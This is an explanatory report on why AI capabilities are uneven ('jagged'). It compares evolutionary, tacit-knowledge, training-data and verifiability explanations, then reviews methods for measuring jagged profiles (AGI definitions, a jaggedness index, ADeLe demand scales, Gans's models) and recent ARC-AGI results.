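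Flat monthly subscriptions may not cover the cost of serving heavy users, according to Keith Lee, an economist whom Rogelberg interviewed. He expects AI companies to start charging by usage instead.

A developer that owns its chips still has to consider the market price. If customers would pay $40 an hour for an AI programmer that costs $5 an hour to run, each one the developer keeps for its own projects costs it $40 an hour in lost sales.

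## Why machine abilities are uneven

However cheap copies of a model become, they can take over only the work that the model can do, and machines don't gain abilities in the order people would expect. Computers could multiply ten-digit numbers in the 1950s, but software couldn't outline the cats in a photograph as well as a person can until the 2010s (Erdil 2024, *Moravec's paradox and its implications*). Researchers have attributed this unevenness to evolution, knowledge that people can't put into words, the supply of training data, and whether a computer can check the answers. These explanations lead to different predictions about what machines will learn next.

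### Old skills and new ones

Moravec described his paradox in the 1988 book *Mind Children*. He wrote that computers could already match adults at checkers and on intelligence tests, but that it was difficult or impossible to give them the perception and mobility of a one-year-old. He argued that natural selection has had up to a billion years to refine the parts of the brain that handle seeing and moving, while abstract reasoning might be less than 100,000 years old. On this view, people find mathematics hard because they are bad at it, so a machine doesn't have to be very sophisticated to do better.

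Two other AI pioneers made related arguments in the same period. Marvin Minsky held that people are least aware of what their minds do best, so they notice the effort of long division but not the effort of recognising a chair. Rodney Brooks said that early researchers had equated intelligence with whatever highly educated scientists found hard, such as chess and proving theorems. In his view, these researchers had overlooked things any four-year-old can do, such as finding the way from the bedroom to the living room.

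For a skill to be hard for machines, Erdil argues, it must be old, and getting better at it must have helped animals survive and reproduce. He adds the second condition because basic communication is very old, yet computers exchange information far faster than people do. Communicating well is little use to an animal if the others around it communicate badly, so natural selection did little to improve the skill. Sight and movement meet both conditions.

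Erdil also asks what evolution could have improved. The brain has about 100 trillion synapses, which would take up 100 terabytes at one byte each, but the human genome holds less than one gigabyte. Genes therefore can't store what an adult brain knows. They can store the brain's general layout and its methods of learning, and Erdil concludes that these methods must be better than AI's for some tasks. They are clearly worse for others, since many language models can read 50,000 words in ten seconds and then answer complex questions about them fairly accurately.

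This account also explains why skills that evolved long ago look easy. Natural selection has made people similarly good at them, and people tend to judge a task's difficulty by how far the best performers are ahead of everyone else. Erdil suggests treating a wide gap among people with equal training as a rough sign that machines will automate a task early. In December 2024 he expected early automation of software engineering, the abstract parts of mathematics and research, novels, music and digital art, and much of senior management. He expected the work of car mechanics, plumbers and surgeons to be automated later.

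Mathematics and programming have since gone much as he predicted, but the same prediction follows from other explanations. The evolutionary account also does not easily explain some of the skills machines have mastered. Coey (2026), in *On Jaggedness*, points out that AI has steadily caught up with people at things our ancestors needed to do well, including recognising faces, producing language and understanding other people.

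Erdil's best example is faces. He counts language as evolutionarily new, and the evidence on understanding other people is mixed. *CogToM* (2026) tested models on many kinds of question about what people think and feel. On most kinds, the models' average accuracy was close to the rate at which two human experts agreed. But on one group of tasks, the experts always agreed and the models were right less than 30% of the time.

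Computer scientist Arvind Narayanan disputes the other half of the paradox, that reasoning is easy for machines, in AI as Normal Technology's *Fact checking Moravec's paradox* (2026). Moravec's evidence included programs like STRIPS, which planned how to stack blocks in the 1970s. Such programs worked only where someone had stated all the rules, and they failed on real problems. Reasoning about open-ended problems takes common sense, which believers in the paradox usually list as hard for machines. Narayanan suspects that abstract reasoning isn't a separate skill, and that nobody can learn it without the evolutionarily older abilities it builds on.

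### Knowledge that people can't write down

The philosopher Michael Polanyi wrote in 1966 that "we can know more than we can tell". A person can pick out a friend in a crowd but can't describe the friend's face well enough for a stranger to do the same. In 2014 the economist David Autor named this Polanyi's paradox and used it to explain which jobs computers had taken over. A programmer has to state every step of a task, so computers replaced workers who followed explicit procedures, such as bookkeepers, much more than cleaners and managers, who rely on judgement they can't spell out.

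Autor's and Moravec's arguments differ on skills that are recent but tacit, such as writing a persuasive paragraph. This skill is a good candidate for early automation on Moravec's account, because it is new by evolutionary standards, but a poor one on Autor's, because nobody can list the rules for doing it.

Machine learning greatly weakened Autor's argument. In his November 2025 essay *Verifiability*, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy explains that programmers used to automate whatever they could specify. Now they specify a goal, such as accuracy at sorting pictures, and the training process searches for a program that achieves it. They don't need to know the rules the program uses. In 2016 Google DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best Go players, even though strong players often can't explain why a move feels right.

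Tacit knowledge is still an obstacle when it leaves no record. A plumber may know by feel when a joint is tight enough, but if nothing measures the force the plumber applies, a model has no examples to learn from.

### What people have recorded

Mineault, Griffiths and Escola argue in *Cognitive Dark Matter* (2026) that AI advances fastest where training data and tests are plentiful. Models learn mostly from text, images and other traces of what people have done, which reveal little about the thinking behind them. A published proof, for example, usually leaves out the failed attempts and the moment when the mathematician noticed a mistake. The paper uses the term "cognitive dark matter" for abilities, such as monitoring one's own work or giving up on a bad strategy, that shape behaviour but are hard to learn from these traces.

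Mineault and colleagues gave three leading models from late 2025 ten attempts each to build a web app with three chess puzzles solvable in one move. The models could write hundreds of lines of working code for a board with movable pieces, but none did the whole task reliably, most often because the puzzles were invalid. In one, Black was already in check with White to move, which the rules of chess don't allow. In separate sessions, Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, kept making such errors despite repeated feedback, even though its program already included a chess library that could have caught them. Mineault and colleagues expect newer models to pass this test but think similar surprises will continue.

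They find a broader sign of the same weakness in METR's time horizons. If a model were equally likely to fail in every minute of a task, its chance of completing a task of length t would be e^(−λt), where λ is the failure rate. The longest task it completed 80% of the time would then be ln 0.8 ÷ ln 0.5, or about 0.32, times as long as the longest it completed 50% of the time. For leading models since GPT-4 the ratio is about 0.2, and for people it is 0.04.

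To compare these ratios, suppose that models and people all succeed at 80% of one-hour tasks. With a constant failure rate, success would fall to 50% on tasks of about three hours. For recent models it falls to 50% at about five hours, and for people at about 25. The ratio for models has hardly changed since GPT-4, while their 50% horizon has grown 240-fold, from 4 minutes to 16 hours. Mineault and colleagues suspect that people do better on long tasks because they notice and repair their own mistakes. The ratio is consistent with that explanation but isn't enough to establish the cause.

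A shortage of data can't fully explain why machine abilities are uneven, because people learn many skills from very little data. Mineault and colleagues note that a teenager can learn to drive in about a dozen hours. Data limits machines so severely because their learning methods need so much of it, which relates to Erdil's point about the brain's advantages. Evolution may explain why people need few examples to learn to grasp a cup, and the supply of data may explain which skills machines can learn without that evolved advantage.

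Mineault and colleagues propose training models on eye movements, recordings of people thinking aloud, and brain activity. They suggest collecting about 500 hours of data before deciding whether to go further. If their explanation is right, models trained this way should improve most at the abilities that ordinary text leaves out, but nobody has yet run the experiment on that scale.

### What a computer can score

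Karpathy's own explanation concerns reinforcement learning. A model can practise a task, he argues, if the task meets three conditions:

- **Resettable:** the model can start a new attempt.
- **Efficient:** it can make a great many attempts.
- **Rewardable:** an automated process can score each one.

Programming meets all three. A model can write a function, run it against a set of tests, and start again a moment later. Karpathy expects rapid progress on such tasks, possibly beyond the best human experts. He expects slower progress on creative and strategic work and on anything that combines knowledge of the world with common sense, since models must learn these by imitation or hope that skills from other tasks carry over. According to Dubach, in *Karpathy's Software 3.0 Playbook*, a later talk by Karpathy used the example of a model that excels at programming but gives bad advice on whether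 to walk to a car wash 50 metres away. (Walking leaves the car at home.)

Narayanan similarly notes that a chess program can play millions of games and learn the result of each, but no one can give a model instant, accurate verdicts on millions of legal arguments.

Karpathy and Erdil disagree most clearly about novel writing and senior management. Erdil expects AI to make early progress on both because people vary greatly in ability and the skills are new. Karpathy's argument implies that progress will come late because no program can reliably score a novel or a corporate strategy.

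In *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026) asked experienced workers to rate models' answers to text-based tasks from across the US economy, most of which have no single correct answer. The workers judged 60% of the answers good enough to use without edits. Models can therefore get quite far by imitation alone, which favours the training-data explanation. Legal work had the lowest success rate of any job family, at 49.8%, which fits Narayanan's argument, though lawyers may simply be stricter judges.

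### Four cases compared

Chess, face recognition, programming and folding laundry show where the explanations differ. "Early" in this table means that the explanation puts the task among the first that machines should master:

| Task | Evolution | Tacit knowledge | Training data | Checkable answers | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | Early | Mixed | Early | Early | Deep Blue beat the world champion in 1997 |
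| Face recognition | Late | Late | Early | Early | Great progress in the 2010s |
| Programming | Early | Mixed | Early | Early | Great progress in the 2020s |
| Folding laundry | Late | Late | Late | Late | Partial progress |

Laundry is the most popular example of the paradox, but it doesn't help us choose between the explanations because they all predict that it will be hard. Folding clothes is a recent habit, but it relies on sight and grip, which are ancient. Few people could explain how they find the corners of a crumpled shirt. The internet has plenty of folding videos, but they don't record what the fingers feel. Karpathy doesn't discuss laundry, but his conditions also imply that it will be hard. A camera could probably score a finished fold, but someone has to crumple the shirt again after each attempt, and a real robot can't make millions of attempts in an afternoon.

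Face recognition is the hardest case for Moravec and Autor to explain. People evolved this skill long ago and can't explain how they do it, yet Mineault and colleagues list it among the abilities that AI has mastered. The other two explanations easily account for this, because developers had huge numbers of photographs labelled with names, and a computer can check each guess against the label. Moravec could reply that he predicted difficulty and that faces did take longer than chess, but his account doesn't explain why machines mastered faces before laundry.

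The training-data explanation does not fit chess well. Deep Blue won mainly by searching through enormous numbers of positions, and later programs became stronger than it by playing against themselves, without studying human games. These self-played games could count as training data, but they are useful only because the rules determine who won, so the data explanation here depends on the answers being checkable.

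Computers did arithmetic in the 1950s but wrote few useful programs of their own until the 2020s. Models had to learn from large collections of human code before their attempts were good enough for reinforcement learning to improve. Evolution can't explain the delay, because programming is as recent as any skill on the list. A lack of checkable answers can't explain it either, because programmers had been running automatic tests for decades.

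Data and checkable answers together best explain why models are better at some computer tasks than others. Imitating human data gives a model a wide range of moderate abilities, and practice with automatic scoring makes some of them exceptional. The evolutionary explanation is more useful for physical skills, where it explains why people need so little practice.

Schaal (2025), in *A theory-based AI automation exposure index*, tried to turn several of these ideas into a forecast for the whole labour market. He had three AI models score more than 19,000 work tasks for how much people's performance varies, how much data exists, how much tacit knowledge the task needs, and how large an advantage the brain has in learning it. Management, science and engineering scored as most exposed to automation, and maintenance, agriculture and construction as least. The scores closely match Erdil's predictions,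 but Schaal based the index on Erdil's essay, and some examples in his instructions to the models may have steered their answers. He didn't compare the scores with how well AI performs the tasks, so the index's predictions still need testing.

### Is the paradox a selection effect?

Narayanan's main criticism of Moravec's paradox is that nobody has tested it. He sorts tasks by whether they are easy or hard for people and for AI, which gives four groups. Researchers ignore the tasks that are easy for both, such as playing noughts and crosses or measuring the brightness of an image. They also pay little attention to tasks that are hard for both, such as predicting stock prices or deciphering lost scripts, because they make no progress on them. That leaves the tasks that are easy for one and hard for the other, and anyone who looks only at those will conclude that what is hard for people is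 easy for AI.

If researchers mostly notice the tasks where people and AI differ, human and machine difficulty can appear negatively correlated even when the true correlation is positive. Suppose that, of 400 tasks, 150 are easy for both people and AI, 150 are hard for both, 50 are easy only for people, and 50 are easy only for AI. Human and machine difficulty then have a correlation of +0.5, on a scale from −1 (exact opposites) to +1 (perfect agreement). If researchers notice all 100 tasks where the two differ but only a tenth of the 300 where they agree, the correlation among the tasks they notice is −0.54.

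An earlier essay, *Moravec's paradox comes from the availability heuristic*, makes the same criticism, arguing that people remember the surprising cases and forget the rest. It holds that a task's difficulty for humans and its difficulty for machines are not closely related, rather than opposite. The essay gives protein folding as an example of a problem that is hard for both, but a commenter noted that the AI program AlphaFold already seemed to make mistakes only on extremely hard or unknown cases. Progress in AI can therefore move a task from one of the four groups to another and create new examples of the paradox.

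The choice of tests also affects how uneven AI's abilities appear. *Natural, Artificial, and Human Intelligences* (2025) describes how AI's strong results on exams written for people led researchers to design new tests around tasks that are easy for people and hard for AI. The ARC-AGI puzzles are one example. Such tests help find weaknesses, but they can't show how common those weaknesses are.

Narayanan also notes that people used to cite computer vision as an example of the paradox and stopped after a breakthrough around 2012. If believers drop each example once a machine masters it, no result can count against the claim.

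Readers who replied to Narayanan on AI as Normal Technology defended a narrower version of Moravec's paradox. One wrote that Moravec was contrasting physical reality with abstractions. The state of a chessboard fits into 32 bytes, while a full physical description of a flower would take more than exabytes (billions of gigabytes). Another accused Narayanan of using "hard" to mean several different things. Searching the web by hand, for instance, is slow and boring, but anyone who can read can do it. A third said the paradox was only ever an ironic observation about things like chess and filling the dishwasher, and that nobody had meant it to cover every task.

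These replies support Moravec's original comparison, which was about perception and movement, better than they support the popular slogan that everything hard for people is easy for machines. A comment on the earlier essay suggests how both sides could be partly right. Within one kind of task, such as arithmetic or recognising objects, the order of problems from easiest to hardest may be almost the same for people and machines. But different kinds of task may need vastly different amounts of computing, so at any given time machines are far ahead of people at some and far behind at others.

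### What a fair test would need

A fair test needs to sample tasks without favoring surprising ones, measure separately how hard each task is for people and for AI, and include physical work. Several recent studies meet some of these requirements, and they mostly find that tasks that are harder for people also tend to be harder for AI.

*Investigating Human--AI Discrepancies via Multiple-Solution Problems* (2026) compared people with three models on five families of puzzles, including mazes, Sudoku and Minesweeper. Within a family, the average correlation between human and machine difficulty was 0.59 for GPT, 0.62 for Gemini and 0.72 for Claude. Correlations between the models were similar, at 0.60 to 0.72. This supports the idea that the same problems tend to be hard for people and machines within one kind of task, but it can't show whether the same kinds of task are hard for both.

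*OSWorld 2.0* (2026) covers a wider range of everyday computer work. AI agents scored badly on 76.3% of the tasks that people rated as hard, 57.4% of the medium ones and 44.4% of the easy ones. Agents therefore did worse on the tasks that people rated as harder, which is the opposite of the popular slogan. But when agents struggled with easy tasks, it was often because those tasks required close attention to the screen or precise timing, which is the sort of weakness that Moravec described.

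The study by Mertens and colleagues comes closest to a fair sample. It covers 41 models and 6,648 tasks from O\*NET, the US Department of Labor's catalogue of what people do at work. Tasks that took people ten times as long were only slightly harder for AI, with the success rate falling from 60% to about 53%. So human and machine difficulty were weakly related, at least if time is a good measure of difficulty for people. But the researchers had GPT-4 remove every task on which a language model was unlikely to save time, and they also left out purely physical work. These exclusions suited a study of automation by language models, but they removed most of the tasks on which Moravec would have expected machines to do badly.

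A better test would draw tasks at random from the whole catalogue, including physical ones, and give them to both people and machines. It would be expensive, and poor results on physical tasks might reflect clumsy robot hands as much as weak AI. It would also miss many everyday skills, because O\*NET lists only paid work. Moravec's main examples were things that one-year-olds do, and job descriptions don't include basic skills like recognising one's mother or crossing a room without falling. Researchers could include such skills by asking volunteers at random moments to write down what they are doing, although people may leave out things they do without noticing.

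## How an uneven profile is measured

The term "jagged frontier" comes from a 2023 experiment by Fabrizio Dell'Acqua and colleagues, who tested GPT-4 on 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group. According to Business Data Solutions' *Dell'Acqua et al. — Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (2026), one group worked without AI, another had GPT-4, and a third had GPT-4 and a short introduction to writing prompts.

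Some of the consultants had 18 tasks that involved inventing a product and planning how to bring it to market. Those with GPT-4 completed 12.2% more tasks than those without it, worked 25.1% faster and scored 40% higher for quality. Others analysed a business case that required combining figures from a spreadsheet with remarks from interviews. The researchers had designed this case so that GPT-4 would get it wrong. Without AI, 84.5% of the consultants reached the right answer, compared with 60.0% and 70.6% in the two groups with AI, an average drop of 19 percentage points.

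*Organization Science* published the study in March 2026 (Harvard D3, 2026), by which time far stronger models had replaced GPT-4. The experiment showed that a model could make skilled people worse at a realistic task, but not how common such tasks were, because the researchers deliberately chose one. It also measured people using a model, so the results depended partly on how much the consultants trusted it. Measuring a whole capability profile requires many more tasks and a way to compare them.

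### Ten abilities from intelligence tests

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) borrows its tasks from human intelligence testing. It defines AGI as AI that matches the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. To measure this, it uses Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a classification of mental abilities that psychologists developed from more than a century of test results. It divides intelligence into ten domains worth ten points each, and each domain into narrower abilities. In mathematics, for example, arithmetic, algebra, geometry, probability and calculus are worth two points each.

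| Domain | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| Reasoning about new problems | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
| Vision | 0 | 4 |
| Hearing and speech | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27** | **57** |

GPT-5 scored 30 points more than GPT-4 but did no better at storing memories, such as what a colleague said yesterday. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that developers hide such gaps by using a model's other strengths to compensate. For instance, a programmer can paste an entire codebase into a model's input so that the model doesn't need to remember it. Relying on long inputs gets expensive, and they expect it to fail on work that builds up over weeks.

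GPT-5 was also slightly more uneven than GPT-4. If each domain is scored out of 100, the standard deviation of the ten scores, which measures their spread around the average, rose from 27 to 31. The true change may have been larger or smaller, because the scale has a floor and a ceiling. A model that is far better at mathematics than any educated adult still gets only the maximum score, so the profile shows a model's weaknesses more clearly than its strengths.

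The total depends on the weights. Equal weights favor breadth, but Hendrycks and colleagues accept that other weights would be reasonable. If the two long-term memory domains together made up half the total weight, GPT-5 would score 43% instead of 57%, and GPT-4 would score 24% instead of 27%. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that a system could score 90% and still be of limited use because it couldn't store any memories, so they recommend publishing the profile alongside the total.

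The definition leaves out movement and touch, so a system could score 100% without being able to pick up a cup. The capability indicators of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) are broader in this respect and include vision, manipulation and robotics.

Google DeepMind published its own list of ten faculties in March 2026. Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, start with eight basic ones: perception, generation (producing speech, text or movement), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (monitoring one's own thinking) and executive functions such as planning. Problem solving and social cognition, which combine several of the others, complete the list. They argue that earlier efforts lacked solid comparisons with people, and propose three steps:

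1. Test the system on a wide range of tasks for each faculty, and keep the tasks private so that the answers can't leak into its training data.
2. Give the same tasks, under the same conditions, to a representative sample of adults who have finished secondary school.
3. Report the percentage of those adults that the system beats on each faculty.

Measuring the percentage of adults a system outperforms can distinguish a system that beats half of all adults from one that beats 99%, which a score capped at the level of an educated adult cannot do. But the profiles Burnell and colleagues published are for hypothetical systems, and the researchers say that good tests are still lacking for much of metacognition, attention, learning and social cognition.

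They also recommend testing a system with its built-in tools, because that is how people will use it. But the result then depends on the software around the model. That software can make a very large difference, as it did when GPT-6 Astra was tested on ARC-AGI-3 with two different harnesses.

### One number for jaggedness

Another Google DeepMind paper, by Morris, Altman and colleagues (2026), *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability*, reduces a profile to a single jaggedness index, J. The calculation has three steps:

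1. For each task, subtract the average human score from the model's score and divide by the standard deviation of the human scores. The result, z, is the number of standard deviations by which the model is above or below the average person.
2. Limit z to a range from −C to C, where C might be 3, so that one vastly superhuman skill can't dominate the result.
3. Take the standard deviation of the z values across all N tasks:

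J = √[ (1/N) × Σ (zᵢ − z̄)² ]

Here zᵢ is the value for task i and z̄ is the average over all tasks. J is 0 if a model is ahead of people, or behind them, by the same amount on every task. The highest possible J is C, which occurs when a model is at the upper limit on half the tasks and at the lower limit on the rest.

Morris and colleagues illustrate the method with two Google models, a mathematics exam (AIME 2025) and the visual puzzles of ARC-AGI-1:

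| | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Gemini 3 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| z on mathematics | 1.99 | 2.29 |
| z on visual puzzles | −1.02 | 0.47 |
| Average z | 0.49 | 1.38 |
| J | 1.50 | 0.91 |

The newer model was better at both tasks, and its profile was less uneven because it improved more on the puzzles. Two tasks are too few to describe a real profile, and the paper presents them only as a worked example.

J depends heavily on the comparison group, even in this small example. Morris and colleagues treat the people who sat the mathematics exam as experts but compare the puzzle scores with an ordinary human average. If typical adults had sat the exam, both models would probably have reached the upper limit of 3. J would then have been about 2.0 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 1.3 for Gemini 3 Pro.

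The limit also makes later models look smoother. Once a model reaches the limit on its best tasks, further progress on those tasks doesn't change J, while progress on its worst tasks lowers J. J can therefore fall because the model's best abilities have passed the top of the scale, even if their lead over people's abilities is still growing.

The choice of tasks is just as important. A list of ten mental faculties is easy to read but may not show which jobs a model can do. Catalogues of practical skills are closer to real work but can be unwieldy. Morris and colleagues mention one with 232 work activities and another with about 14,000 skills.

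### Average people, experts or the best?

Suppose that two AI systems and three groups of people take the same four tests, with these scores in per cent:

| Test | System A | System B | Average adults | Experts | Best people |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal questions | 55 | 90 | 40 | 85 | 95 |
| Debugging | 35 | 90 | 20 | 85 | 95 |
| Reading charts | 95 | 50 | 80 | 90 | 100 |
| Scheduling | 95 | 50 | 80 | 90 | 100 |
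| **Average** | **70** | **70** | **55** | **87.5** | **97.5** |

Both systems average 70%. Each system's unevenness is the standard deviation of its four gaps, where a gap is the system's score on a test minus the human score. This leaves out the division by the human standard deviation to keep the arithmetic short.

| Compared with | Spread of A's gaps (points) | Spread of B's gaps (points) | Tests A wins | Tests B wins |
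|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average adults | 0 | 46 | 4 | 2 |
| Experts | 24 | 23 | 2 | 2 |
| Best people | 24 | 23 | 0 | 0 |

Compared with average adults, System A has a perfectly even profile, because it scores 15 points higher on every test, while System B's is extremely uneven. The two profiles are about equally uneven when compared with experts. Average adults do much worse on legal questions and debugging than on the other tests, and so does A. Experts do about equally well on all four, so A's weakness on those two tests shows up only in the comparison with experts.

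The right comparison depends on the question. Average adults are a reasonable baseline for asking how humanlike a system's abilities are. An employer asking whether AI could do a lawyer's work needs to compare it with lawyers, and Morris and colleagues likewise favour comparison with experts where a skill has economic or safety implications. The best human performers are the right standard for asking whether a system could do something no person has done. The "experts" in the table are different people on different tests, and a lawyer who scores 85% on legal questions may be hopeless at debugging. A system that scores below the experts on every test may therefore still be more versatile than any individual.

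### Predicting success from a task's demands

All these scores change when the questions get harder, even if the model stays the same. In *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025) tried to separate question difficulty from model ability with a method called ADeLe, which starts with what each question demands rather than with a model's score.

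Each question is rated on 18 scales, which run from 0 (no demand) to 5 or more. Eleven cover mental abilities such as logical reasoning and understanding other people's minds, five cover fields of knowledge, and the last two cover how unusual the question is and how long it takes. The length scale distinguishes a hard problem from a series of easy ones. Ten simple additions in a row are more likely to produce a mistake than one, but they don't take more mathematical skill.

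GPT-4o then rated 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks on every scale. On a sample of questions, its ratings agreed closely with those of five people.

To measure a model's ability on one scale, Zhou and colleagues use the questions on which no other demand is higher than the one being measured. They plot the model's success rate against the level of that demand and fit a curve. The ability is the level at which the model would succeed half the time, much as a 50% time horizon is the length of task at which a model would succeed half the time. On knowledge of the natural sciences, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B had an ability of 4.3 and answered 62% of the relevant questions correctly. Repeating the hardest of those questions 500 times would have lowered that percentage to below 40% but left its ability at 4.3.

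The ratings can also be used to predict results on new questions. If a model has an ability of 2 on some scale and a question demands 4, the model will probably fail, however strong its other abilities are. For each of 15 models, Zhou and colleagues trained a simple program to estimate the chance of success from a question's 18 ratings and how easy the answer was to guess. They tested it on pairs of questions, one that the model had got right and one that it had got wrong, and checked how often the program gave the first a higher chance. It did so 84% of the time on new questions from familiar tasks, 81% on unfamiliar tasks and 75% on unfamiliar benchmarks, compared with 50% for random guessing.

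A language model trained on the text of the questions matched the simple program on familiar tasks, but it scored only 79% on unfamiliar ones, and its accuracy fell sharply on unfamiliar benchmarks. This is good evidence that the 18 scales capture something about why models fail, not only the quirks of particular tests. The language model took 300 hours to train on a GPU for each model whose results it had to predict, while the simple program took four seconds on an ordinary processor.

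*Nature* published the study in April 2026. According to Cambridge Judge Business School's *New study's model predicts how AI will perform on unseen tasks* (2026), the study helps explain why researchers had reached opposite conclusions about whether AI can reason. Some of their tests needed only basic problem-solving, while others needed advanced logic and specialist knowledge.

ADeLe covers only text, and only about 300 of its questions test understanding of other minds. It also had too few very hard questions for the best models of early 2025, so today's models would need a harder set. The method estimates a model's abilities from that model's results alone, so people would have to be tested on the same scales to measure how uneven a model is compared with people.

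### One general factor, many shared gaps

Some measures assume almost the opposite of a jagged profile. Epoch AI's Capabilities Index combines results from many benchmarks into one number per model, and Zhu's price study also rated models on a single scale. A single score works if models that do better on one test usually do better on the rest, so that one general factor explains most of the differences between them.

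There is evidence that a common factor underlies many of a model's abilities. Hendrycks and colleagues cite two studies from 2024 which found that many abilities improve together as the amount of computing used in training increases. In *LLM Jaggedness Unlocks Scientific Creativity*, Mathur, Boscoboinik and colleagues (2026) asked 30 versions of 19 models to keep producing new ideas until they repeated themselves or stopped making sense. Scores on general and scientific questions had a correlation of 0.76, so either score could account for about 58% of the variation in the other.

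A general factor and a jagged profile can exist together, because they answer different questions. Suppose three models and a group of people score as follows, in per cent:

| Test | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 50 | 70 | 90 | 40 |
| Law | 45 | 60 | 75 | 50 |
| Counting objects | 5 | 10 | 15 | 95 |

The models rank in the same order on every test, and the correlation between any two tests is +1. One number per model explains all the differences between them. Yet even the best model scores 80 points below people at counting and 50 points above them in mathematics. Factor analysis, the usual method for finding a general factor, uses how far each model's score is from the models' average on each test. If every model is bad at counting, the average is low too, so the shared weakness drops out of the calculation.

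The unevenness reappears when the people are added to the sample as a fourth test-taker, and the correlation between mathematics and counting falls from +1 to −0.6. Compared with the people, the models are relatively strong in mathematics and relatively weak in counting, and the gap between the two widens from 100 points for Model 1 to 130 for Model 3. A model can therefore rise on a general index while becoming more uneven compared with people.

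The strength of a general factor also depends on which models are in the sample. In the ADeLe study, overall accuracy ranged from 10% for an old model to 84% for OpenAI's o1. Across a range that wide, almost any two tests will correlate, because the best models beat the worst at nearly everything. The leading models differ less overall, so their particular strengths affect the correlations more. Zhou and colleagues note that factor analyses of language models have produced different factors within months as newer models were added to the sample.

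Mathur and colleagues found differences of this kind despite the high correlation. Anthropic's models did better on scientific questions than their general scores suggested, while OpenAI's seemed to level off. A version of Claude 3.7 Sonnet was strongest in neuroscience and weaker in fundamental physics. Stronger models also varied more from question to question, but this is weaker evidence of unevenness because the test counted ideas, and a model that produces more ideas has more room to vary.

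A single index is useful for tracking progress from one model to the next and for guessing which of two models will do better on an ordinary benchmark, but it doesn't show whether either can do a particular person's job.

### When a user's tasks aren't average

An average benchmark score can mislead a buyer even when it is accurate. Gans (2026) points out in *Artificial Jagged Intelligence*, a working paper from the US National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER), that a benchmark tests one mix of tasks while every organisation has its own. If an organisation relies most on the tasks that a system handles worst, the system does worse in use than on the benchmark.

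If s is the success rate on a kind of task, b its share of the benchmark and w its share of the user's work, then:

success in use − benchmark score = Σ (w − b) × s

Systems A and B from the earlier example both score 70% when the four tests count equally. Suppose 80% of an office's work is reading charts and scheduling, with the rest split evenly between legal questions and debugging. System A would succeed on 85% of the office's tasks and System B on 58%. For an office with the opposite mix, A would succeed on 55% and B on 82%. Gans recommends that AI companies publish results for each category of task, so that customers can calculate their own average.

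A second problem arises even when a user's tasks are a fair sample of all tasks. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (Gans, 2026) uses the example of a bridge whose spans alternate between 2 metres and 8 metres. The short spans are stiff and safe, and the long ones sag. The average span is 5 metres, but someone walking across spends 80% of the time on the long ones, so the average span under the walker's feet is 0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × 8 = 6.8 metres.

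The full model replaces the bridge with a line of possible tasks. The AI knows the right answers at points scattered randomly along the line, with an average of λ points per unit of length, and it fills in the gaps by drawing straight lines between them. The true answers wander unpredictably between those points. In a gap of length X, the expected squared error at a distance d from one end is:

d × (X − d) ÷ X

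The error is zero at either end of a gap and largest in the middle, and it averages X/6 over a gap of length X. The average gap is 1/λ long, but a random task is more likely to fall in a long gap, so the gap around it averages 2/λ. The average error is therefore 1/(3λ), twice the average error in a gap of average length.

Let q be the expected error at which using the AI is no better than doing without it. A user who can't tell which tasks the AI handles well should adopt it only if q is at least 1/(3λ). For high-stakes work, q is small, so λ has to be large for adoption to be worthwhile.

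In this model, progress reduces errors but leaves the AI just as uneven. Doubling the number of known points halves the average gap and the average error, but users still experience gaps twice as long as the average. This result depends on new knowledge arriving at random. Developers could reduce the unevenness by finding the longest gaps and filling them first. If the same number of supports were spaced evenly, every span of the bridge would be 5 metres, and the walker's average would fall from 6.8 metres to 5.

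Users gain more if they can tell in advance where the AI is reliable. A walker who refuses any span longer than 6 metres would stay off the bridge if the supports were hidden, but could use the 2-metre spans if they were visible. A user who knows which tasks the AI handles well always gets some benefit, even when its average performance is too poor to rely on. The consultants who trusted GPT-4 with the second business case lacked that knowledge. Gans expects people to acquire it slowly through experience, especially when their tasks differ in many ways.

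## Which gaps in reasoning and perception have closed

Findings about a model's weaknesses can be out of date within a year. Several gaps between machines and people that looked hard to close in early 2025 had closed by the summer of 2026. Others have narrowed but remain wide, including some in skills that most children have.

### Puzzles with unfamiliar rules

ARC-AGI, which dates from 2019, tests whether a system can work out a rule it has not seen before. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the same hidden rule turns the first grid of every pair into the second. The solver must find the rule and apply it to a new grid. In a made-up example, each first grid contains three grey shapes and a red dot, and in each second grid the shape nearest the dot has turned red.

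The second version, ARC-AGI-2, came out in 2025 with harder rules. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (Margondai, Rader and colleagues, 2026) reports that people succeeded in 62% of 13,405 recorded attempts, in a median time of 2.2 minutes, and that essentially every puzzle was solved by at least one person. The average person's score is usually given as 60%. OpenAI's o3 scored 3.0% in May 2025.

By February 2026, eight of the fifteen best systems listed by Stanford HAI had passed 60% on ARC-AGI-2, led by Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think at 84.6%. GPT-5.5 then scored 85.0% at about a seventh of the cost per puzzle, according to *OpenAI's latest model GPT-5.5 tops leaderboards*. The best score reached 92.5% by July. Models had gone from almost nothing to well above the average person in about nine months, although people who pooled their answers would still do slightly better. Lists of lasting human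 advantages go out of date just as quickly. Margondai and colleagues, using scores from 2025, describe ARC-AGI-2 as one of the more durable ones.

ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaced the grids with small games that come without instructions, so players also have to explore and plan. People can solve every game. ARC Prize based the human baseline on about 500 members of the public, whom it did not select for skill at puzzles. The score depends on whether a player finishes the game and how many moves it needs.

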